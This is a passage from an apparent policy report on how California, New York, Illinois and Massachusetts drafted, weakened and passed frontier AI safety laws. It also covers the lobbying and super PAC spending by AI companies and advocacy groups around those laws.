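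Funding for this work has grown, and groups that favour tougher rules can now afford a steady presence in statehouses, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, a summary of a September 2026 Politico report. Some of these groups receive support connected to Anthropic, but the summary does not include the amounts or the recipients' names. Much more is known about Anthropic's election spending.

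### Companies and trade associations

Companies can lobby under their own names or through trade associations. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Eight members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto it, complaining that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener said members of Congress had never before lobbied against one of his state bills.

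Industry groups, like their opponents, find experts and build coalitions. The associations against SB 1047 included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Chamber of Progress' campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, collects objections from computer scientists, start-up founders and a free-market think tank.

For SB 53, several associations chose the position "oppose unless amended", which tells a legislative sponsor that concessions could end their opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) sent a joint letter that reads in places like a list of drafting instructions. They wanted the bill to:

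- cover dangerous models from small companies as well as large ones;
- make clear that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified;
- leave whistleblowers to existing law;
- give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

They also called the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use unnecessary. The Assembly passed the bill without further changes, so these last requests failed. However, Wiener had already narrowed the bill in about a dozen ways to meet opponents' concerns.

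In Illinois, the two largest specialist AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed SB 315, while the trade associations NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The associations argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The Center thought this argument weak, since audits begin only in 2028 and auditors mostly check a company against its own published promises. This is a good reply on timing but a less persuasive one on method, because some companies' promises are too vague to audit, as the Center notes, and more time will not fix that unless the companies rewrite them.

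OpenAI has also used the courts, subpoenaing Calvin for all his documents about SB 53 or the bill's possible effect on the company, according to The New Republic. Answering such a subpoena takes a small staff's time away from legislation, whatever the company's reason for sending it.

### Election money on both sides

Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates' campaigns. Most of the money went into congressional races, but it matters to state bills because state legislators often want to run for Congress and Congress could preempt their laws.

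Leading the Future, which favours light national rules, launched in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The group has one affiliate that supports Democrats, another that supports Republicans, and a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

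On the other side, Public First supports stricter rules. Its super PAC received $40 million from Anthropic in two donations, according to Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026). The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
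| Position on AI rules | Light-touch federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Leading donors | Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Supported candidates who won | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
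| Spending in Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 percent and Public First had 59 percent, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Leading the Future's biggest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Its Republican arm and Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC, spent $4.8 million supporting her. Public First also backed losing candidates, including several Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

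White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, tried to remove the effect of safe seats by looking only at competitive races. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve races called by the morning after the election. This is weak evidence about AI money in particular, because she counted it together with the larger sums from the cryptocurrency industry. Democrats also did well nationally, so some Republicans with industry money would have lost whatever their views on AI.

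The contest most relevant to state legislators was the June primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, in which Bores, a legislative sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Leading the Future could present the result as a warning to any legislator thinking of regulating AI. But the race does not show that the side with more AI money wins, because Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by either NDTV Profit's figure of $15 million or Earle's estimate of $10 million for groups connected to Anthropic.

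Other results weakened the warning. Wiener and Rutinel won seats in the House of Representatives with help from Public First, which passed $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. In a Utah state senate primary, Fiefia beat an incumbent whom Leading the Future supported. Fiefia had earlier dropped a bill on AI and child safety under pressure from industry and the White House, and after winning he said he would revive it. According to PYMNTS, the prospect of well-funded challengers seemed capable of stopping state bills in late 2025, but by September 2026 many lawmakers thought that fighting the industry would help them win votes. In an NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

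The two super PAC networks appear to have pulled back. They spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped, with only 5 percent of their direct spending going to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis reported by HR NEWS. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Leading the Future still intends to spend again in 2028.

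### Do a few donors write the laws?

Critics of the safety movement can make a serious case that a small network of people and donors influences these bills. The same two groups sponsored both of California's bills, one lawyer worked on both, and perhaps 15 people in the state do this work full time. Anthropic has connections to the funding of some advocacy groups and has given $40 million to a super PAC, whose network then helped the legislators who sponsored the first two enacted laws run for Congress. This can affect legislators' behaviour even without a deal, because ambitious legislators can see which bills attract generous supporters.

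However, the election spending came after SB 53 and the original RAISE Act had passed, and it paid for campaigns rather than drafting. It is evidence that donors reward these legislators, but not that donors wrote their bills. The rival network also depends on a few rich people, so if such reliance discredits one side's proposals, it discredits the other side's too.

The sponsoring groups did not fully control the text. They supported independent audits in SB 1047, yet SB 53 became law without an audit requirement. Newsom's expert panel supplied much of the reasoning for SB 53, and its three leaders did not owe their positions to AI safety donors. One of them, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, leads an AI start-up whose investors include Andreessen Horowitz. The Assembly approved SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, more support than a few specialists could have produced on their own.

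The charge is therefore more convincing about the agenda than the final wording. Without Encode and its allies, California might well have had no bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, because few voters were asking for one. But once the bill existed, people with other interests could change almost any part of it. Other sponsoring groups in California, including unions and business associations, have the same power to put a bill on the agenda, and the state at least names them. The better complaint is that it is harder to find out how much money these groups receive, and from whom.

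### Do the largest developers write rules they already meet?

Much of the evidence for this charge comes from SB 53's supporters. Anthropic wrote to legislators that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Secure AI Project's coalition called the duties "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that the bill would turn voluntary commitments into law. According to the Assembly committee's staff, even the much stricter SB 1047 would have required risk assessments that broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

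Some critics go further and suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it hurts competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat whom Earle quotes, said that a company benefits from rules that hinder its rivals. Large companies in other industries often benefit this way, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales than small ones can.

These laws are poorly suited to protecting large AI companies from smaller rivals, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a point Anthropic makes in its own defence. A start-up with less revenue has lighter duties and faces no fine under the acts for failing to publish or report. It was the trade associations, whose members include large technology companies, that asked California to cover small developers' models as well. The Anthropic rivals that SB 53 burdens most are companies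 such as Google and Meta, which can easily afford to comply.

Anthropic also gives a reason to require what companies already do. As models become more powerful, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work and publish less about it, and a common rule makes that harder for all of them. This argument justifies a minimum standard, because a company that would keep its promises anyway loses little by making them binding and gains some protection against a rival that would not. It does not show that the minimum is high enough.

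The laws also require more than companies were already doing. The associations would have had little reason to object to quarterly reports on internal use, new whistleblower rules and million-dollar penalties if these had placed no burden on companies. The Illinois audit goes further, because an auditor may reject a vague promise that a company's own staff accepted. According to The New Republic, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat it as compliant with California's requirements because it had signed a voluntary code in the European Union. A company that already met every state requirement would have gained little from that request beyond less paperwork.

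Even if large developers did not write SB 53, it is harder to rebut the more modest charge that they benefit from how mild it is. They fought SB 1047, which would have let the state restrict what they released. SB 53, the law that passed later, mostly requires them to publish and follow their own plans. They give up little by supporting such a law, and their support may weaken the case for a tougher one.

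## How California and New York weakened their bills before signature

The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model posing an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Neither ban became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after its sponsors had agreed to replace most of it with wording from California's SB 53. California's legislature had also weakened SB 53 before passing it, removing an audit requirement in the final weeks.

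### What SB 1047 asked of developers

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 required developers to make a first check before training a model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to decide whether it could rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability". This meant an ability that would make it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or through crimes committed by the model itself. A developer that ruled this out had to certify its decision under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false certificate could have been a crime. A developer that could not rule it out had to adopt safeguards, and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have received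 the certificates and written safety standards.

By the time the legislature passed the bill in August, the certificate had gone, but the safeguards applied to every covered model, generally one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set out duties for each stage:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control, and adopt a written safety protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it.
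- Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not go ahead if the risk was unreasonable.
- From 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to send the attorney general a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

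Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their biggest customers were and whether they planned to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. If the computing cost $200 million, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Most of the duties required only reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, which means acting as a sensible person would in the same position. A developer was therefore not automatically liable for a catastrophe involving its model.

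### What Wiener conceded in August 2024

Anthropic asked for many of the changes between the spring and August versions. In a July letter to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if Wiener substantially revised it. The company agreed that AI developers had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risk, but thought the state should not choose their precautions while researchers were still working out which ones were effective. It mentioned that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when first applying it to a product launch.

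Anthropic proposed that companies choose what goes in their safety plans and publish them. Before any disaster, the state would mostly punish companies for having no plan, or for ignoring or lying about the plan they had. A company would share liability for a disaster if defects in its plan had materially contributed to it.

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them with the reasons for each. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill that passed that month and with SB 53 a year later.

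| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Did SB 1047 as passed meet it? | Did SB 53 as signed meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but a nine-member board remained | Yes |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes |
| Drop rules on uniform prices for models and computing | Yes | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | No | Yes |
| Before any harm, enforce little beyond honesty and keeping to one's own plan | Partly | Yes, broadly |
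| Make a developer share liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Yes, broadly | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, 72 hours | Yes |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No, but with lighter duties | Yes |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence work | No | Yes, as lawful federal activity |

SB 53 came closer to Anthropic's requests than the amended SB 1047 did, and on liability it was weaker than what Anthropic had offered. Wiener advertised this, ending a social media message about the 2025 bill with the words "No liability", according to MultiState. The match does not prove that Anthropic obtained each of these terms, since trade associations had objected to some of the same clauses. But Anthropic would not support SB 1047 in July 2024 because it was too strict, and fourteen months later California enacted a law milder than the company's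 own counter-proposal.

Some of the August amendments made SB 1047 stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, the state would write binding rules for auditors, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented the results could face penalties. KQED's *California Blinks* slightly overstates another change when it reports that Wiener removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The bill that passed still allowed penalties for a violation that posed an imminent threat, and it let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to comply.

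Wiener gained little support in return for the amendments. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its harms, as Fortune (2024) reported, but OpenAI and the trade associations stayed opposed. The Senate had passed the stricter text by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to Bustamante, and passed the amended text by 30 to 9. The campaign against the bill had grown in the meantime, so the lost votes don't show that senators disliked the amendments.

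### The arguments, and Newsom's veto

Wiener argued that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill covered, such as shutting down a power grid or building a chemical weapon, and that AI could make this easier. OpenAI (2024) replied in a letter that such threats were national security matters for federal agencies with the expertise to handle them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the bill's safety protocols and new board only to argue that the federal government should do this work.

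In a letter asking for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected more directly to the bill's contents, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees", liability "regardless of culpability", intrusive customer checks and shutdown mandates. The complaint about guarantees applied better to the earlier text, because Wiener had by then replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care". A milder version of the objection still applied to the release ban, since a developer could not be certain in advance what a court would consider an unreasonable risk.

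In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence while smaller ones became dangerous. He also criticized it for ignoring how people used a model, since a large system doing basic tasks would face the same strict rules as one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how their abilities are developing. But he rejected the argument that California should leave the subject to the federal government, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

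Newsom's objections about size and use apply equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 has the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, and applies regardless of where a customer deploys a model. His stated reasons therefore cannot fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. SB 53 also required much less of companies than the vetoed bill, and its reasoning came from experts Newsom had chosen.

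Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office while SB 1047 was moving through the legislature, so he bargained with companies without knowing what the governor would accept. He later attributed the success of SB 53 to working more closely with AI companies and Newsom's office, according to CPO Magazine.

### From "trust but verify" to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted AI experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The experts summed up their approach as "trust but verify", meaning transparency for public safety combined with rules flexible enough to encourage innovation. Manatt's *California Privacy and AI Roundup 2025* (2025) calls SB 53 a slimmed-down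 SB 1047 that incorporates the group's findings.

Wiener's July 2025 draft applied the "trust but verify" slogan. It let each developer decide how to manage catastrophic risk, but required developers to publish their plans and report incidents. It also protected employees who spoke up and provided for an outside auditor to check that companies did what they had promised. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, one of the sponsoring groups, called the transparency duties "evidence-generating policy" because the reports would help legislators target later rules. This answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

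SB 53 was at its strictest in July, when it went to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. The committee decides privately which expensive bills go forward. It released SB 53 on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and on 5 September legislators made dozens more changes. By the time of the final votes, SB 53 had lost:

- the requirement for independent audits, which had been one of the expert report's main recommendations;
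- nine-tenths of its maximum fine for the gravest violations, which fell from $10 million to $1 million;
- the duty to report any theft or unauthorised alteration of model weights that could lead to safety risks, which now applied only after a death or injury;
- whistleblower protection for contractors and for employees outside critical safety roles.

It also did not let the attorney general read the passages that companies blacked out of their published plans, as SB 1047 would have.

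One late change made California's bill stricter. The July draft defined an event as catastrophic if it caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the September amendments lowered the threshold to 50. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had challenged Wiener about the higher number at a hearing. "We had to pick a number," said Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust.

Removing the audit changed the bill more than any other edit. Without the audit, verification depends on state officials, a few protected employees, and outsiders who see only the published documents. The deletion is hard to reconcile with Newsom's demand for rules based on expert advice, because the experts had recommended outside checks.

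SB 53 fines companies for breaking the act's own rules, such as the duty to report, not for causing a disaster. Victims could still sue under ordinary law. The Public Press's calculation that a $1 million fine for a disaster with 50 victims comes to $20,000 per life is therefore misleading. The cut to the fine matters because it makes a deliberate breach cheaper for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

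It is not known who asked for each deletion. Mebust said the changes came out of discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He also said that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, the trade group. Wiener told the Public Press in mid-September that he could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they could not answer questions about individual edits. A later San Francisco Public Press article reports that legislative officials then refused to release correspondence with industry, citing an exemption in the state's open-records law, and that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying to influence SB 53. Anthropic therefore had access and an interest in the text, but this evidence does not connect it to the removal of the audit requirement.

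### The RAISE Act before and after

New York's legislature passed its bill on 12 June 2025, three and a half months before SB 53 became law. The table compares Gluck's summary of that version with the act as amended in March 2026.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
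| Release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Scale of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 72 hours |
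| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Transparency report for each new model | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes, every three months |
| Independent audit | None listed | No |

The legislature probably removed the audit requirement before it voted, so Hochul does not seem to be responsible for the removal. MultiState found an audit requirement in earlier drafts, but Gluck's summary of the June text does not list one.

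Removing the release ban was the largest concession. Gluck calls the ban "strict liability", meaning responsibility without fault, but the word "unreasonable" in it suggests a judgment about which risks a careful developer would take. The amended act leaves that judgment to the company.

After the switch from a spending test to a revenue test, the main duties no longer applied to well-funded companies with little revenue. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that the spending test would also have covered companies in China and elsewhere with lower revenues.

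The Public Press says the amendments turned incident reporting from an early-warning system into a record of disasters. Most of the evidence supports this. If a criminal gang stole a developer's model weights, the June text would probably have given the developer three days after discovering the theft to tell the state, whereas the amended act lets it wait until someone is hurt. But the description is incomplete, because developers must still give early warning when a model deceives them in a dangerous way.

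The replacement was stronger than the June text in some respects. It added two duties from California's law, one to publish a transparency report for each model and one specifically about risk from internal use. It also adopted California's lower casualty threshold.

### How Hochul obtained the rewrite

A governor of New York can wait until the end of the calendar year to sign or veto a bill, and Hochul used that time to negotiate with the legislature. After Newsom signed SB 53 in late September, she had a finished text from another large Democratic state, and she opened by offering it almost word for word. City & State reports that she treated this as her best offer and that the talks at first seemed deadlocked.

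Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told the Public Press that Hochul's staff insisted on a law modelled on California's and that legislators could not change their minds. The resulting amendment was 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the act it replaced.

Legislators won some changes to Hochul's offer. They restored the 72-hour deadline in place of California's 15 days, required more detail in safety frameworks, and secured the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, still judge the two laws overwhelmingly alike. The new office may prove the most valuable addition because it can ask for more information without the governor and legislature having to bargain again.

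After Hochul signed the original act in December, the legislature could have let it take effect unchanged by refusing to pass the amendment, as the Public Press notes. It passed the amendment as promised, presumably because a governor who could not rely on such promises would veto more bills.

Opponents campaigned hard against the bill during the six-month wait for Hochul's decision. American Innovators Network, a group supported by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs. Hochul travelled to San Francisco to raise campaign money with the help of Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the head of the trade group Tech:NYC. Both organisations had lobbied against the bill. But Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought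 Hochul nearly $250,000, with AI experts and software engineers among the guests. She was raising money from both sides, so the donations alone do not explain her decision.

### Did pressure lower the standards, or buy a law?

Critics conclude that industry pressure and the threat of a veto lowered the standards. The clearest evidence comes from New York, where both chambers had already passed the stricter text. Of the 79 letters to legislators, 73 supported it, as did 84 percent of the public in a poll. Only the governor could still block it, and nearly every major change came from her proposal. Gounardes said that he and his colleagues felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

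The sponsors argue that broader bills would not have become law, and that the narrower ones gave later legislators something to build on. California's experience supports the first argument, since SB 1047 failed and the narrower SB 53 became law. Bores made the second argument for New York, saying that its additions proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The law Illinois enacted in July 2026 also supports him, because it combines California's wording with an independent audit.

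These accounts are compatible, because a governor who can veto a bill can also demand changes in return for signing it. They differ on whether the sponsors conceded more than they had to. The sponsors of SB 53 may well have. Newsom's own experts backed the audit requirement, and a Democratic governor in Illinois signed a bill with one ten months later, with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. But those companies' position in 2026 is poor evidence of what they, or Newsom, would have accepted in September 2025.

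It is even harder to tell in New York, because Hochul's offer is known, but it is not known what she would have done if legislators had rejected it. A veto would have left the state with no law on catastrophic AI risk, and the sponsors accepted a weaker law instead.

Gounardes called himself "happy where we ended", but said he would try again to fix the reporting rules.

### Fear of losing business

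Newsom's own remarks are the best direct evidence that competition for business mattered. Twelve days before the veto, he told a technology conference in San Francisco, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He added that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have a profound effect on the state's competitiveness. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that he also spoke at the event of a deep responsibility to address the more extreme dangers.

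Opponents of SB 1047 had encouraged the worry that it would drive AI business out of California. OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) said the bill would have put the state's place as the global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk". These predictions came from people who wanted the bill to fail, and the veto meant that nobody could test them.

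Leaving California would probably not have helped a company much. SB 1047 defined a developer by what it trained and did not require it to be based in California, so a company that moved to Texas but still sold its model to Californians could have expected the state to apply the law to it. Lofgren also warned that companies would withhold models, which was more plausible legally, but companies that did so would have given up a very large market.

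Newsom's remarks show that he feared for California's lead in AI, but not that he feared losing it to another state, as a race to the bottom between states would require. He could equally have been worried about slower research or foreign competitors. In his veto message, he praised the state's AI industry and warned against curtailing innovation, but he did not mention companies moving away.

The evidence for New York is thinner. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that Hochul gave no public explanation for moving toward California's text, and they suggest that she thought it less likely to provoke the industry. Hochul offered developers the same rules as California's and then accepted slightly stricter ones, whereas a governor trying to lure them away from California would have offered lighter ones. She may have wanted to avoid being the stricter state, or found it convenient to use a text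 that the industry already had to comply with.

Whatever Hochul's motive, California's law led New York to weaken its bill before adding provisions that went beyond California's. Newsom boasted in January 2026 that New York had "adopted our approach". Copying another state's law can therefore lower a state's standard if it was planning something stricter, or raise it if it was planning nothing.

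## How Illinois, Massachusetts and California built on earlier laws

Illinois had no law on catastrophic AI risk when its legislators took up text from the California and New York laws in spring 2026, so copying it could only raise the state's standard. The legislators also added the independent audit requirement that California had removed from SB 53. In July, the Massachusetts Senate went further and proposed outside testing of the models themselves. In November, a California state agency recommended mandatory safety standards and a power to shut down models. Of these three texts, only the Illinois one is law.

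### Three bills in Illinois

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI backed it. The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" from its frontier model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, 2026).

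Suppose a developer skipped a biological-weapons test that careful companies normally run, and its model then helped someone kill 200 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the families could win by proving that the developer had not taken reasonable care and that this contributed to the deaths. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove that the developer intended the deaths or knowingly ignored a serious risk of them. Because this protection applied only when there were at least 100 casualties, the developer could still have been liable under ordinary negligence law if the same carelessness had led to ten deaths.

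SB 3444 did call for the kind of document California requires. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, the protocol had to cover the thresholds at which a model poses a critical risk, the measures to reduce that risk, and any use of outside assessors. But Munis notes that the bill had no way to enforce this, so a developer that published nothing would only have lost the shield. A company could also qualify for the shield by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

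Two law professors told Munis that the bill required too little. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, so a test of intent or recklessness holds companies to a very low standard. Courts have not settled whether AI development is that kind of activity. Even if it is not, the bill's shield would have blocked the ordinary negligence claims that victims are most likely to bring. OpenAI defended the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

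Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, which combined catastrophic risk with child safety. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 3261 defines catastrophic risk using California's wording. The bill would have required developers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan" and report incidents, and would have made them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. In the House, Representative Didech proposed requiring a similar plan, whistleblower protection and third-party audits of large frontier developers (Didech, in *HB4705*).

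SB 315, the bill that became law, contains neither the shield nor the child-protection plan.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from developers | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
| What developers publish | Safety protocol and transparency report, in return for the shield | Public safety and child protection plan | Safety framework, transparency reports and audit reports |
| Liability for harm | Only if intentional or reckless | New liability for serious harm to children | No shield and no new liability |
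| Outcome | Not enacted | Not enacted | Signed in July 2026 |

### Why OpenAI changed its position

In 2024, OpenAI argued that catastrophic threats were a matter for the federal government. WTOP reports that in April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer, from OpenAI's global affairs team, told an Illinois Senate committee that the company still preferred federal leadership but also saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks". By late May, OpenAI had endorsed SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice, almost certainly OpenAI. The company calls its strategy reverse federalism, in which large states pass matching laws that together act as a national standard.

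The change was probably less dramatic than it looks. Experts had told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI gave up a shield it had little chance of getting. In return it could have a law that mostly repeated its existing duties in California. The audit was new but would not begin until 2028. OpenAI also opposed the Massachusetts Senate's stricter proposal that summer and recommended the Illinois model instead, which suggests that it wanted uniform state rules more than stricter ones.

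Anthropic says it was the first AI developer to support SB 315, according to a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats.

### The audit and the votes

TechNet, the trade group that had opposed SB 53, was still worried about the audit when a committee took up SB 315 on 20 May. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This is partly a misreading, because the Illinois audit tests compliance rather than the safety of models. But deciding whether a company substantially kept a loosely worded promise takes judgment, and two auditors could disagree.

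Legislators kept the audit but set it to start in 2028, which MultiState calculates gives the new auditing profession roughly a year and a half to build up expertise. The Senate approved the bill by 52 to 5, with all five opponents Republicans, and the House approved it by 110 to 0. The audit evidently lost the bill little support. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both favoured the bill, legislators could vote for it without opposing the two companies most affected.

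WTOP names Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI Project, as one of the advocates who shaped the Illinois bill, SB 315. His organisation had also sponsored SB 53. Wisor called SB 315 a huge step forward but pointed out that a developer could pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. He wanted outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge whether a model was ready for release.

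### Massachusetts: from a commission to regular testing

Massachusetts legislators had already tried both of California's approaches in separate bills. S. 37 resembled the vetoed SB 1047. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's summary, its provisions included a shutdown mechanism, a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and customer checks by operators of large computing clusters. *Senate No. 2630* used SB 53's definitions, including its narrow rule on stolen model weights, and left the use of outside evaluators to the developer, according to CSIS.

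In July 2026, legislators turned to the governor's economic development bill, which had a much better chance of passing because it also paid for housing, research and local business. The House approved its version 148 to 2, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026).

During the House debate, Representative Cusack proposed adding a close copy of SB 53 with several stricter provisions. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* would have required a yearly compliance audit and an outside evaluation of each developer's models every 180 days. It would also have counted any theft of model weights as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, and applied the heaviest duties to any frontier developer that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That threshold would cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue. The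 House does not seem to have adopted the amendment, since Ryan reported in August that House members had yet to agree to the Senate's AI provisions.

The Senate's first draft was much milder. On 16 July its Ways and Means Committee released a version that required safety frameworks and let the attorney general sue developers that broke the rules. It did not require audits, but it set up a commission to consider requiring them, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*.

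A week later, senators replaced that study with requirements for audits and model testing by adopting amendment 471, from Senator Rush. The amendment also deleted another section of the bill, probably the one creating the commission. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) lists the amendment alongside unrelated measures, such as new rules on scooters. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the full bill just after midnight on 24 July.

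Some accounts say the testing would happen every four months and others say six. The text of amendment 471, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), requires an outside evaluation at least every 120 days, or about every four months. The six-month figure may come from a separate requirement that developers publish their own risk report and renew it at least every 180 days. It may also come from the House amendment, which set 180 days for both the evaluation and the report.

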